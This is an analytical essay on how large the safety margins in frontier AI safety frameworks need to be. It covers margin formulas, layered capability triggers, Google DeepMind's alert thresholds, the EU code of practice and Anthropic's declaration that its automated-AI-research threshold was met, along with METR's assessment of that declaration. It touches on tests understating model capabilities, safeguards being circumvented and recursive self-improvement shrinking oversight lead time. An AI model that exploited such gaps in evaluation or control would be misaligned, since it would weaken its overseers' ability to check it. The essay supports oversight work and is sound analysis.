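The Chinese company Moonshot reported that its model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent on a hacking test, up from 33 percent for its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The new model would have scored 90.5 percent if Moonshot had not removed material about cyberattacks from the training data.

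Two scores aren't enough to establish a trend, so converting the gain into months requires an assumption. One is that each doubling of a model's cyber time horizon also doubles its odds of success on the test. Rising from 33 to 90.5 percent multiplies the odds by 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 20 months at AISI's pace of 4.7 months each. If each doubling of the horizon quadrupled the odds instead, the gain would correspond to about 10 months. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October, so if K3 was the predecessor, the gain took three months and was several times what the trend would predict under either assumption.

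Some of this gain was probably catching up. AISI found that two other recent Chinese models with public weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A company that closed a gap of that size while the leaders advanced another three months would make seven to ten months of progress in three months. That could explain all of the gain on the lower estimate but only about half on the higher one. Kimi models had also improved in large steps before. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 scored 6 points above Kimi K2.6, which was three months older, and 6 points is about five months of growth at the frontier.

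A jump in a follower's capabilities adds less new danger to the world than a jump by the leading company, because someone already has a model with the same skill. It still matters for the follower's own commitment, because Moonshot's safeguards have to suit Moonshot's models. A buffer based on the leaders' steady growth would have been much too small for this jump. Moonshot also published the new model's weights in November, which it can't undo.

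Removing the hazardous data doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5 to 19 percent. Under the assumption that put the gain at 20 months, the removal undid about five months of it. The rest remained, presumably because much of hacking ability is ordinary skill with software, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

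## How large the margin must be

A safety buffer has to cover growth in capabilities during the same delays that set the lead time: the wait for the next tests, the testing itself and the work on safeguards. It also has to allow for tests that understate a model's capabilities and for the chance that the next model is well ahead of the trend.

A developer can express each of these as a multiple of effective compute, and the multiples multiply:

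*margin = growth between checks × growth during testing × growth during work on safeguards × allowance for test error × allowance for a jump.*

The three growth terms all use the same growth rate. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, it grows by G^(m/12) in m months, so only the total number of months matters. Saving a month of testing therefore reduces the required margin as much as saving a month of building.

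### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a company tests every three months, takes one month to test and decide, and needs four more months to finish safeguards it has already begun. It assumes its tests could understate a model's capabilities by 5x. The table uses the same two growth rates as before and leaves out jumps for now.

| Part of the margin | At 9x a year | At 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
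| Three months between checks | 1.73x | 3.00x |
| One month of testing and decision | 1.20x | 1.44x |
| Four months to finish safeguards | 2.08x | 4.33x |
| Allowance for test error | 5x | 5x |
| **Whole margin** | **about 22x** | **about 94x** |
| **Margin if training stops at the trigger** | **about 10x** | **about 22x** |

The 5x allowance is reasonable if testers already use the best known prompting, tools and fine-tuning, but too small if they don't, because many of the single improvements that Davidson's group surveyed were worth more than 5x.

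A margin of 22x means the trigger must go off on a model with less than 5 percent of a dangerous model's effective compute. At 94x, the figure is about 1 percent. The company therefore needs a test that can detect early signs of danger in a much weaker model, which is harder than the arithmetic suggests.

The best way to shrink the margin depends on the pace of progress. Halving the test error halves the margin at any pace. Testing every month instead of every three months cuts the margin from 22x to 15x at the ordinary pace, but from 94x to 45x at double that pace, which is about as good as halving the error. Better elicitation is therefore worth more than faster procedures when progress is slow, while both matter when it is fast.

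The time needed to put safeguards in place can affect the size of the margin more than any other factor. If it took 20 months from the trigger, about as long as Anthropic took to go from its first policy to ASL-3, the margin would need to be 405x at the ordinary rate and about 33,000x at twice that rate.

### Adding an allowance for jumps

Nobody knows how large a jump the margin should allow for, but measured trends give some idea. A model at the top of Epoch's normal range would be about five months ahead of schedule. At 9x a year, five months of growth is 2.5x, which raises the margin from 22x to 54x. This covers only ordinary scatter. Claude Mythos Preview was perhaps 16 months ahead of the earlier pace on cyber tasks. Sixteen months of growth is 19x, so allowing for a repeat of that would instead raise the margin from 22x to 405x.

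These conversions assume that a month of progress on a benchmark corresponds to a month of growth in effective compute. They may also count some errors twice, because an apparent jump in a model's abilities can come from testers getting better at bringing them out. Even so, the allowance for jumps could easily be the largest term in the formula, and it has the least evidence behind it.

### What a promise to pause is worth

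The margin has to cover the four months of work on safeguards only because the company keeps training in the meantime. If it stops training when the testers report that the trigger has been met, the required margin falls to about 10x at the ordinary rate and 22x at double that rate. If it stops as soon as testing begins, the figures are about 9x and 15x.

A credible promise to pause therefore substitutes for margin. In the example, it replaces a factor of 2.1 at the ordinary rate of progress and 4.3 at double speed. If the safeguards took 20 months, it would replace factors of 39 and about 1,500. The promise replaces the most margin when progress is fast and safeguards take a long time, but a company also has the strongest reasons to break the promise then, because a long pause would put it furthest behind its competitors.

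Even with such a promise, quarterly checks and a month of testing would have reduced Anthropic's old 6x buffer to only 2.9x for test error at the ordinary rate of progress, and 1.4x at twice that rate.

A pause can't replace the rest of the margin, because the company can't stop in response to a test it hasn't run yet or one that wrongly shows the model to be safe.

Most companies' commitments are too weak to justify the smaller margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about serious steps such as pausing, and that it's often unclear who has the final say. A company with such a vague commitment should plan on the 22x margin, because it may well keep training while it builds its safeguards.

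METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies still behind the leaders, contains a stricter version. If a company that adopts it can't confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches the model's capabilities, it must halt frontier development until it can. The company also may not train a model further than a committee and an outside organization have approved. An outsider could check whether a company had kept these promises, though METR describes many of the details as placeholders.

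Pausing also takes preparation. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) suggests that companies and governments consider what arrangements a pause would need, such as changes to service-level agreements, the contracts that promise customers a certain standard of service. A company that would breach hundreds of contracts by withdrawing a model will hesitate to withdraw it. Contracts matter less for a pause in training, which customers may not notice for months.

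A pause also affects the next margin. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models AI development under restraint, points out that a company's installed compute keeps growing during a pause, so the company reaches each later level of capability with more compute. If its stock of chips triples every year, it will have 1.4 times as much compute after a four-month pause. Its first training run afterward could be correspondingly larger or faster, so the company should recalculate its margin before starting that run. However, safety research can continue while capability research stops, so the company should also know more by then.

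### Layered triggers

A single trigger should go off very early so that slow work on security can begin, but a trigger that early is a poor reason to stop training. Developers can avoid this conflict by using several triggers, with responses that become more disruptive with each one.

In METR's template, for example, the outermost layer is a general-capability alarm. The company picks ordinary benchmarks in question-answering, mathematics and programming, and sets a threshold on each somewhat below the scores of the best models of early 2024. A model that reaches the threshold on any benchmark triggers the alarm.

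The next layer is a set of cheap tests related to the dangers themselves. One is BioLP-Bench, which covers biological laboratory protocols. The average expert scores 38 percent on it, while OpenAI's o1 scored 33 percent and GPT-4o 20 percent. The template lets the company choose its own limit, and a limit of 25 percent would have caught o1 but not GPT-4o. Reaching either layer triggers more intensive testing, as does special training on chemical or biological data, whatever the model's scores. The innermost layer is the danger level, which comes with requirements for security and deployment.

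A weak model can score zero on every dangerous task and still get an informative score on general ones, so the general alarm can give warning much earlier. In the example with 20-month safeguards, a company could set this alarm 405x below the danger level and start building the safeguards when a model reaches it. The nearer threshold would then need a margin of only 10x, to cover checking, testing and error, because the safeguards should be ready to switch on by the time they are needed.

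METR also asks companies to publish two scores for each danger. The "early warning threshold" is the score below which the company is confident that a model is not dangerous. The "hazardous capability indicator" is its best estimate of what a dangerous model would score. The gap between them is a safety buffer measured in test points. The template also calls for scaling laws that relate test scores to training compute. A company could use these to convert the gap into a multiple of training compute and compare it with the margin it needs.

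Training compute can serve as an even earlier filter, because a company knows the figure before training starts, but it is a very rough guide to danger. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using it to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, and using capability thresholds to decide when a company must add safeguards. A filter based on raw compute goes out of date as algorithms become more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a fixed limit set 22x below the danger level will have no margin left after 2.8 years.

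### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind quantified its buffer in a footnote to the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The company wanted early warning tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical capability level. The interval between tests was also 6x, so in the worst case the buffer left no room for the time testing takes or for errors beyond those the company had allowed for in setting the alert.

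If safeguards were late, the company would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The second option can be sensible when the first test was crude, but including it meant that the company had not firmly committed to a pause, which made the smaller margin harder to justify.

By 2025, Google DeepMind described the same idea without specifying a multiple. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states that the company sets alerts significantly below each critical level. If a model stays under the alert, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular tests will reach the critical level. The company also runs tests when there is an exceptional jump in capabilities, but this helps only if something other than those tests reveals the jump.

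The March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered one of these alerts, for a danger level called Cyber Uplift Level 1. A model at that level could cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more compared with 2024 AI tools. On a new benchmark, the model solved 11 of 28 medium challenges and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google DeepMind considered the hard challenges representative of real attacks, and concluded that the model was below the danger level but revisions in the next few months might reach it. The company began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

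The alert also changed what the company had to test when it revised the model in May. It relied on the March results for biology and the other areas where the model had stayed under the alert, but it had to rerun part of the cyber tests because the model had reached the alert for Cyber Uplift Level 1. The new version solved 13 medium challenges and the same number of hard ones, and the company judged it still below that level.

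Two later models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the cyber alert threshold but not the danger level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which reproduces part of Google's own card. This does not make the 2025 alert false, because Google had said only that a dangerous model was possible. If Google set the danger level correctly, the episode suggests that the buffer was wide enough for several releases. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, welcomed the disclosure but objected that Google alone decided where the threshold lay, whether the model had crossed it and how to respond.

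Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "tracked capability levels" below some of the critical ones. As well as giving early warning, these mark less severe dangers that need their own safeguards. The company may also test more often or move an alert if the rate of progress suggests that its buffer has become too small, but it does not commit to doing so. Under the formula, faster growth requires this adjustment.

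Under another provision, Google DeepMind may decide on specific safeguards only when a model reaches the tracked or critical level, because it can't always anticipate the right ones for models beyond the current frontier. The buffer's lead time is then of little use, because engineers don't yet know what to build.

### The European Union's safety margin

The European Union's code of practice, published in 2025, turns the margin from a design choice into a requirement for the companies that sign it. The text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, tells companies to include a safety margin whenever they judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must suit the risk and take three kinds of uncertainty into account:

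- changes in the sources of risk, such as improvements in capability after the assessment;
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as under-elicitation or a poor record of accuracy in similar assessments;
- failures of safeguards, which someone might circumvent, disable or subvert.

The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. The formula's growth terms cover improvements after an assessment, and its allowance for test error covers under-elicitation. The formula assumes that safeguards will work once they are finished, so it has no term for their failure. If attackers can get around a filter in a month, finishing it on time gives the company only a month of protection. A company that follows the code therefore has to allow for such failures in its margin too, or build safeguards strong enough to survive some of them.

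Signatories may proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable. If they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before proceeding. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. Before release, they must send the EU's AI Office a report that describes their safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for proceeding would no longer hold.

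Even without a required number, a regulator can ask a company that allows 2x for test error how it arrived at that figure. Such questions have carried more weight since August 2, 2026, when the European Commission's enforcement powers began, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies must comply with the AI Act, though they can choose to do so in a way other than following the Code.

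### How reactor engineers calculate a margin

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem and have far better data for it. A reactor's protection system acts automatically when a measurement, such as pressure, reaches a *trip setpoint*. The *analytical limit* is higher than the setpoint and is the reading at which the plant's safety analysis assumes protection begins. The safety limit, which the plant must not exceed, is higher still. ISA (2000), a society of instrument engineers, explains that engineers find the analytical limit by working through the most severe accidents the plant is designed for, then put the setpoint far enough below it to allow for instrument errors.

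*Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, endorses a standard requiring that allowance to cover each random source of error with 95 percent probability, at 95 percent confidence. An engineer who assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed could meet this standard by taking the largest error from at least 59 independent measurements, since the chance that all 59 fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95^59, or just under 5 percent.

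AI developers have nothing like this for dangerous skills. Even Epoch's index of general capability had only 13 record-setting models in its recent trend. If they were independent samples, the largest deviation among them would have only a 49 percent chance of covering at least 95 percent of future models.

Under the standard, engineers who lack data may use a cautious upper estimate, but they must document their reasons. The 5x allowance for test error is such an estimate, so a developer can reasonably use it but should explain why it chose 5x rather than 2x or 20x.

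The standard also helps decide whether to multiply every allowance in full. Independent random errors rarely all go the wrong way at once, so engineers combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The NRC describes an instrument that may drift by 0.25 percent every six months and goes 24 months between calibrations. The calculated total drift is 0.5 percent if the four periods are independent and 1 percent if the drift continues in one direction.

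For AI, the second method is usually right. Effective compute only grows between checks, and weak elicitation only makes a model look less capable. These two errors don't offset each other, so a developer should multiply the allowances for both in full. Only the ordinary scatter of models around the trend might justify the smaller combined allowance.

AI developers could also copy how reactor operators learn from their mistakes. When technicians test an instrument, they record how far it has drifted, and if the drift is outside a set band, they have to check whether the instrument still works properly. NRC's *Set Point Drift in Instrumentation* notes that strict reporting rules produced so many reports of drift that the regulator took it up as a general safety issue. AI developers could retest old models with the latest prompting and tools, then publish how much the original tests had missed.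 After a few years, they would have a measured allowance for test error instead of a guess.

Other inputs will be harder to get. Engineers can calculate what pressure would damage a reactor and how fast the pressure might rise in an accident. AI developers have no analysis that shows what score on a hacking test would make severe harm likely, and nobody can put a comparable limit on how much better the next model will be. Even with these advantages, reactor operators made mistakes. According to the NRC, inadequate allowances for drift caused operational problems, and when plants introduced formal programs, they found that their calibration procedures conflicted with their engineering calculations.

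### The cost of false alarms

A margin that covers the worst case will usually be wider than necessary. In the 22x example, a model progressing at the ordinary rate takes almost 17 months to get from the trigger to the danger level. If the tests are accurate and catch the model just as it reaches the trigger, the safeguards are ready five months later, about a year before the company needs them.

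The danger level is uncertain, and if it is already too cautious, a wide margin below it adds unnecessary caution. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. This can make a threshold too strict, since malicious people may not get access to the model and society may improve its defenses. Koessler and colleagues still recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of risk are unreliable.

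Another drawback of very wide margins is that engineers who start work 405x below the danger level may build some of the wrong safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that suitable safeguards are hard to anticipate far in advance. At that distance, general improvements to the security of model weights are a safer choice than a filter designed for one particular misuse.

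Layered triggers considerably reduce the delay that a large margin causes. Suppose a company trains ten models. Six set off the outer alarm, and two of those six also reach the nearer threshold. If the outer alarm leads to two weeks of extra testing and the nearer one to a four-month pause, the company loses about 11 months. If it had paused for four months at every outer alarm, it would have lost two years.

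A company can also move an alarm that goes off too soon. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework allows this when the model is still far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable. Correcting a badly placed alarm is reasonable, but a company could also move one to avoid delaying a product. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it, and says developers should agree on thresholds when they design the tests, not after seeing the results. A good compromise would be to let a company move an alarm for future models but still require the full response for the model that set it off.

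### Whether a large jump defeats any fixed margin

A large enough jump in capabilities will exceed any margin a company chooses. A 54x margin would fail against a jump like the one in cyber capabilities, and a 405x margin would fail against a larger one. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that thresholds need safety margins precisely because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

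Both points are right, but a margin that covers only growth between checks and test error is still worth having, because that growth happens every time and test error is common. For jumps, a company may do better to take smaller steps than to keep widening the margin. The outside approval in METR's template works this way. Before each further round of training, the company has to argue in writing that the next model won't pass a danger level for which safeguards are missing. A company that planned to grow a model tenfold could stop and test it at every doubling, and would probably see coming any jump that built up over the whole run.

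Smaller steps won't help if a dangerous skill appears within a single doubling. Tests of that skill would show nothing beforehand, so the company would need a trigger that measures something else. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes making training compute the main trigger for a pause, partly because capability tests miss unknown ways for a model to fail. It recommends using tests to adjust the limit as methods improve, and keeping a substantial safety margin while tests remain imprecise.

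A compute limit will misclassify many models, though. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, calls a limit below the current frontier the most cautious option but warns that it may create unnecessary burdens. Models at the frontier may already be dangerous, and the capabilities of models beyond it are hard to predict. Compute is therefore a better trigger for securing model weights than for a long halt to development. Securing weights protects against dangers nobody has thought to test for.

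## The automated AI research threshold that was declared met on a forecast

So far the growth rate has been an outside input to the formula. In automated AI research, the models affect that rate, because a model that is good at AI research makes the next one arrive sooner. A developer's progress therefore speeds up as its models approach the danger level, and the same buffer lasts fewer months.

### A buffer worth fewer and fewer months

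Suppose a company's effective compute starts out growing at the ordinary rate of 9x a year, and the speed of progress doubles with each 9x increase. The first 9x takes 8.7 months instead of 12, because progress speeds up during that period. The second takes 4.3 months and the third 2.2.

| Buffer | Lead time at a steady 9x a year | Lead time if speed doubles with every 9x |
|---|---|---|
| 9x | 12 months | 8.7 months |
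| 81x | 24 months | 13.0 months |
| 729x | 36 months | 15.1 months |
| Any size | No limit | Never more than 17.3 months |

The last row is the main problem, because Anthropic took about 20 months to get from its first policy to ASL-3, and no buffer would provide that much time under these assumptions. If speed rose by only 50% with every 9x, the longest lead time a buffer could provide would be about 30 months. (In years, this maximum is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of the factor by which speed rises.) A company can get more lead time than this only by starting work before the acceleration begins.

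The assumption that speed keeps doubling is a strong one. Forethought, a research organization, examines two obstacles to it. A fixed stock of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models can take months. Forethought expects both to slow progress but finds plausible ways around them, since better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. The process is usually called recursive self-improvement, but as METR (2026) pointed out in July, some people use that term for any feedback from a model's abilities to the next model, and others only for strong feedback. The table assumes strong feedback.

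### What counts as crossing the threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 8, 2026, has a threshold for AI that automates research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research itself. Its models can meet the threshold in two ways. One is by being able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

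- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has sustained, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI.
- The doubling must plausibly owe a lot to automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff or more compute, so that the trend would probably bring further acceleration.

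The 9x and 81x in these calculations come from the policy's illustration of "double the rate", which Anthropic says is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. Compute and algorithms each contribute 3x to the ordinary 9x. If compute still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold to reach 81x. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress has to run at triple its usual speed to double the overall rate.

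Tripling the rate of discovery requires speeding up researchers more than threefold, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which labor and experiments matter equally. In that model, tripling the rate of discovery with no extra compute for experiments takes nine times the labor. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to roughly ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. By the same model, an AI that doubled what each researcher got done would speed up algorithmic progress 1.4 times and overall progress about 1.2 times.

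This makes output per employee a poor guide to the threshold. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but according to the company's *When AI builds itself*, that figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, infers that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the code was as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagree. Even if Kwa is right, a gain not far above 2x would leave overall progress well short of doubling.

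The "then" part of this commitment does not require Anthropic to pause alone, which is a change from its earlier policies. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep complete logs of its AI development, systematically check how its models behave, improve its internal red-teaming, and write risk reports that at least one outsider reviews. It recommends far more for the industry as a whole, including security at roughly RAND's SL4 and controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing its models.

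### From "not yet" to "met" in three months

METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and agreed that the risk was very low, but found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research well before fully automating it. METR recommended supplementing a staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", with evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

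In its next risk report, published on August 14, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, though ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found "noticeably less conviction" behind the rating. The public version reported a considerable speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in it was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true overall figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speedup of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" was a more informative description than "less than two".

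METR has a point. At 1.97 times the ordinary speed, effective compute grows 76x in a year, which for planning purposes is the same as the 81x growth at 2 times. A reader who knew only that the figure was below 2 might have guessed 1.3, which gives 17x. Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, but it left out how close the figure was to 2, which mattered most to anyone estimating the remaining lead time.

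The rest of the sequence came quickly, and mostly in documents meant for investors, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public:

- **November 2.** Anthropic amended its prospectus. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, noted new text on AI safety, and Cotra quotes the company as saying that it "may imminently meet" the dramatic-acceleration threshold.
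- **November 5.** METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research, along with a longer assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models.
- **November 10.** Anthropic amended the prospectus again and declared the threshold met, on the basis of models it expected to have.

The August report and the declaration were only 88 days apart. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so someone who read only those reports could have missed the whole change.

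METR's finding that the July 15 models posed a low risk of catastrophe is compatible with its view that they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, because such a threshold is meant to be crossed while the risk is still low. Doubling the speed of a company's research halves the lead time that any given buffer provides, but it doesn't by itself mean the company has lost control of anything.

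### How METR estimated the acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on unusually deep access. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and didn't get a chance to.

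The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one trend to scores before October 2025 and another to scores after it, dating unreleased models from the day most employees could use them. Mowshowitz (2026), cited earlier as thezvi, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a one-time step at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the scores of public models alone. With the recent internal models included, that explanation no longer fits, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9.

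The table shows METR's estimates and what each would do to a 9x buffer, which lasts 12 months at the old speed.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate | Lead time from a 9x buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 6.3 months (4.3 to 8.0) |
| Other reasonable analyses of the index | 1.1 to 2.9 | 4.1 to 10.9 months |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 8.6 months |
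| Overall judgment of most of the team | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | About 6 months; 4.0 to 9.2 |

The 1.5 to 2.8 interval reflects only uncertainty in the models' scores. Different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are produce the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, which would make its later gains look too large, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

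All these figures concern well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a gradable result. Research also involves deciding which experiment to run next, and METR was unsure how far the gains extend to such work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic therefore had not crossed the threshold by the first route, which is replacing its researchers with AI.

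The staff's accounts are suggestive at best. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This is close to Cotra's estimate of ten, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people are poor judges of their own speed.

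### Whether Anthropic had already crossed it

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Speaking for herself, she concludes that the threshold "has already been crossed". This is reasonable on a plain reading of the threshold, because progress has roughly doubled and METR attributes most of the increase to AI.

The threshold is higher on a stricter reading of the policy, which compares progress partly with the rate Anthropic would *expect*. That could mean the rate it would expect today without much help from AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If progress now runs at 2.0 times the old rate, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and Anthropic would be running at 1.2 without it. Doubling that would take progress at 2.4 times the old rate, which is inside METR's range but above its central estimate.

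The other comparison might also make the threshold harder to meet. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which METR noted may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, and a faster baseline would reduce the ratio.

The observed evidence puts Anthropic near the threshold, and whether it has crossed depends on the wording. METR's caution ("plausible") seems better supported than Cotra's conclusion if only what Anthropic had *observed* counts. But the policy also counts what Anthropic expects, and there the company's own declaration supports Cotra's conclusion.

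### Why a forecast has to do the work

A doubling in the rate of progress is hard to detect at first. Epoch's public index rises about 14 points a year, and the normal range for the next record-setting model extends about 6 points above the trend. If the rate doubled overnight, scores would pull away from the old trend at 14 points a year and take about five months to leave that range. At 81x a year, effective compute would grow 6.6x in those five months, exceeding Anthropic's entire original buffer before anyone could be confident that progress had sped up.

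The real case took longer. METR dates the faster progress from October 2025. In the spring of 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* said that an acceleration led by Anthropic might be starting but that it was "too early to tell", which was a sensible reading of the public evidence. METR published its estimate in November 2026, 13 months after the change it describes. Later that month, Kinniment and colleagues reported that relevant capabilities were becoming harder to measure, and they were testing public models, which trail the ones companies already use internally.

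Waiting for proof would therefore use up the time in which proof is useful, so adding "or expect" improves the threshold. Anthropic can see how its next models are doing in training, and it forecasts their results. If those forecasts show progress doubling, it has good reason to act before the models exist.

The weakness is that Anthropic doesn't specify how far ahead it must look, or how confident it must be, to "expect" doubled progress. A company that acted at a 10 percent chance and one that waited for 90 percent could both claim to follow the policy, and the second might act many months later.

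Outsiders also have little to check such a forecast against. The models it concerns are unfinished, and the data behind it are among a company's most valuable secrets. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included details of forecasts and bottlenecks, estimates of algorithmic progress and key intermediate measures. The public can read METR's conclusion about the past but can't examine the kind of evidence behind Anthropic's forecast.

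Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that McCandlish argued the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. The second reason deserves some weight, because if the evidence of acceleration partly reveals how to accelerate, publishing it would shorten everyone's lead time. But this doesn't explain why a government body shouldn't see the evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

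In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different part of the August report for METR, using only the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. In November, METR had access to far more information but could publish far less of it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

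METR is fairly independent of the AI companies it evaluates, but not completely. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticized redactions.

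A company could let outsiders check its forecasts without publishing its methods. It could give an evaluator a dated prediction, such as a 70 percent chance that its best internal model will exceed a certain score by April, and let the evaluator announce in April whether the model did. One such forecast would prove little, but after ten or so, outsiders would know whether the company tends to predict acceleration or notice it late.

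Companies list risks generously in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions, so "may imminently meet" could reflect a lawyer's caution as much as a researcher's forecast. A claim to be doubling the pace of progress might also attract some investors. Both are reasons to declare the threshold met early, while the costs of new safeguards are a reason to wait. Outsiders cannot tell from the filing alone which reasons weighed more.

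### Waits of 14 days and of 60 to 90 days

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that included speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Under the proposal, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Anthropic set itself a wait of 14 days and also delayed training.

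Both measures can be called a "pause", but a wait keeps an existing model out of the work on its successor, while a delay to training postpones the creation of a model. Only the delay reduces the risk of theft, because during a wait the weights are already in storage. Neither is a halt to AI development, which Amodei still considers infeasible and undesirable.

How much a wait slows a company depends on how quickly one model follows another. Todd notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. Suppose each model takes 90 days to build with the previous model's help. A 14-day wait stretches the cycle to 104 days and slows progress by at most 13 percent. Waits of 60 to 90 days stretch it to 150 to 180 days and slow progress by at most 40 to 50 percent. The true effect would be smaller, since researchers would keep working with the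 older model during the wait.

If AI has doubled Anthropic's speed, the longer wait could at best cancel most or all of that gain. The 14-day wait would leave the company at more than 1.7 times its old speed, so it is more useful as time for testing. METR usually needs at least a week or two for a time-horizon evaluation, so 14 days allows a basic outside check but leaves hardly any time to act on the result. Sixty days would fit the six-week round of tests in the earlier example. Neither wait is long enough for engineers to build serious new security.

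### Anthropic's case for going on

Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, so a careful company at the frontier does more good than one that has dropped out. Job candidates and customers reward responsible practices, and competitors then copy them. He admits that leading the field also accelerates it. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

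The first part of this argument is stronger than its critics usually acknowledge, and the decision to give METR access is an example. No other company had shown an outside evaluator so much about its research, and the doubling would have been much harder to establish without that access. If other companies now give evaluators access on similar terms, the practice will have spread as Amodei describes.

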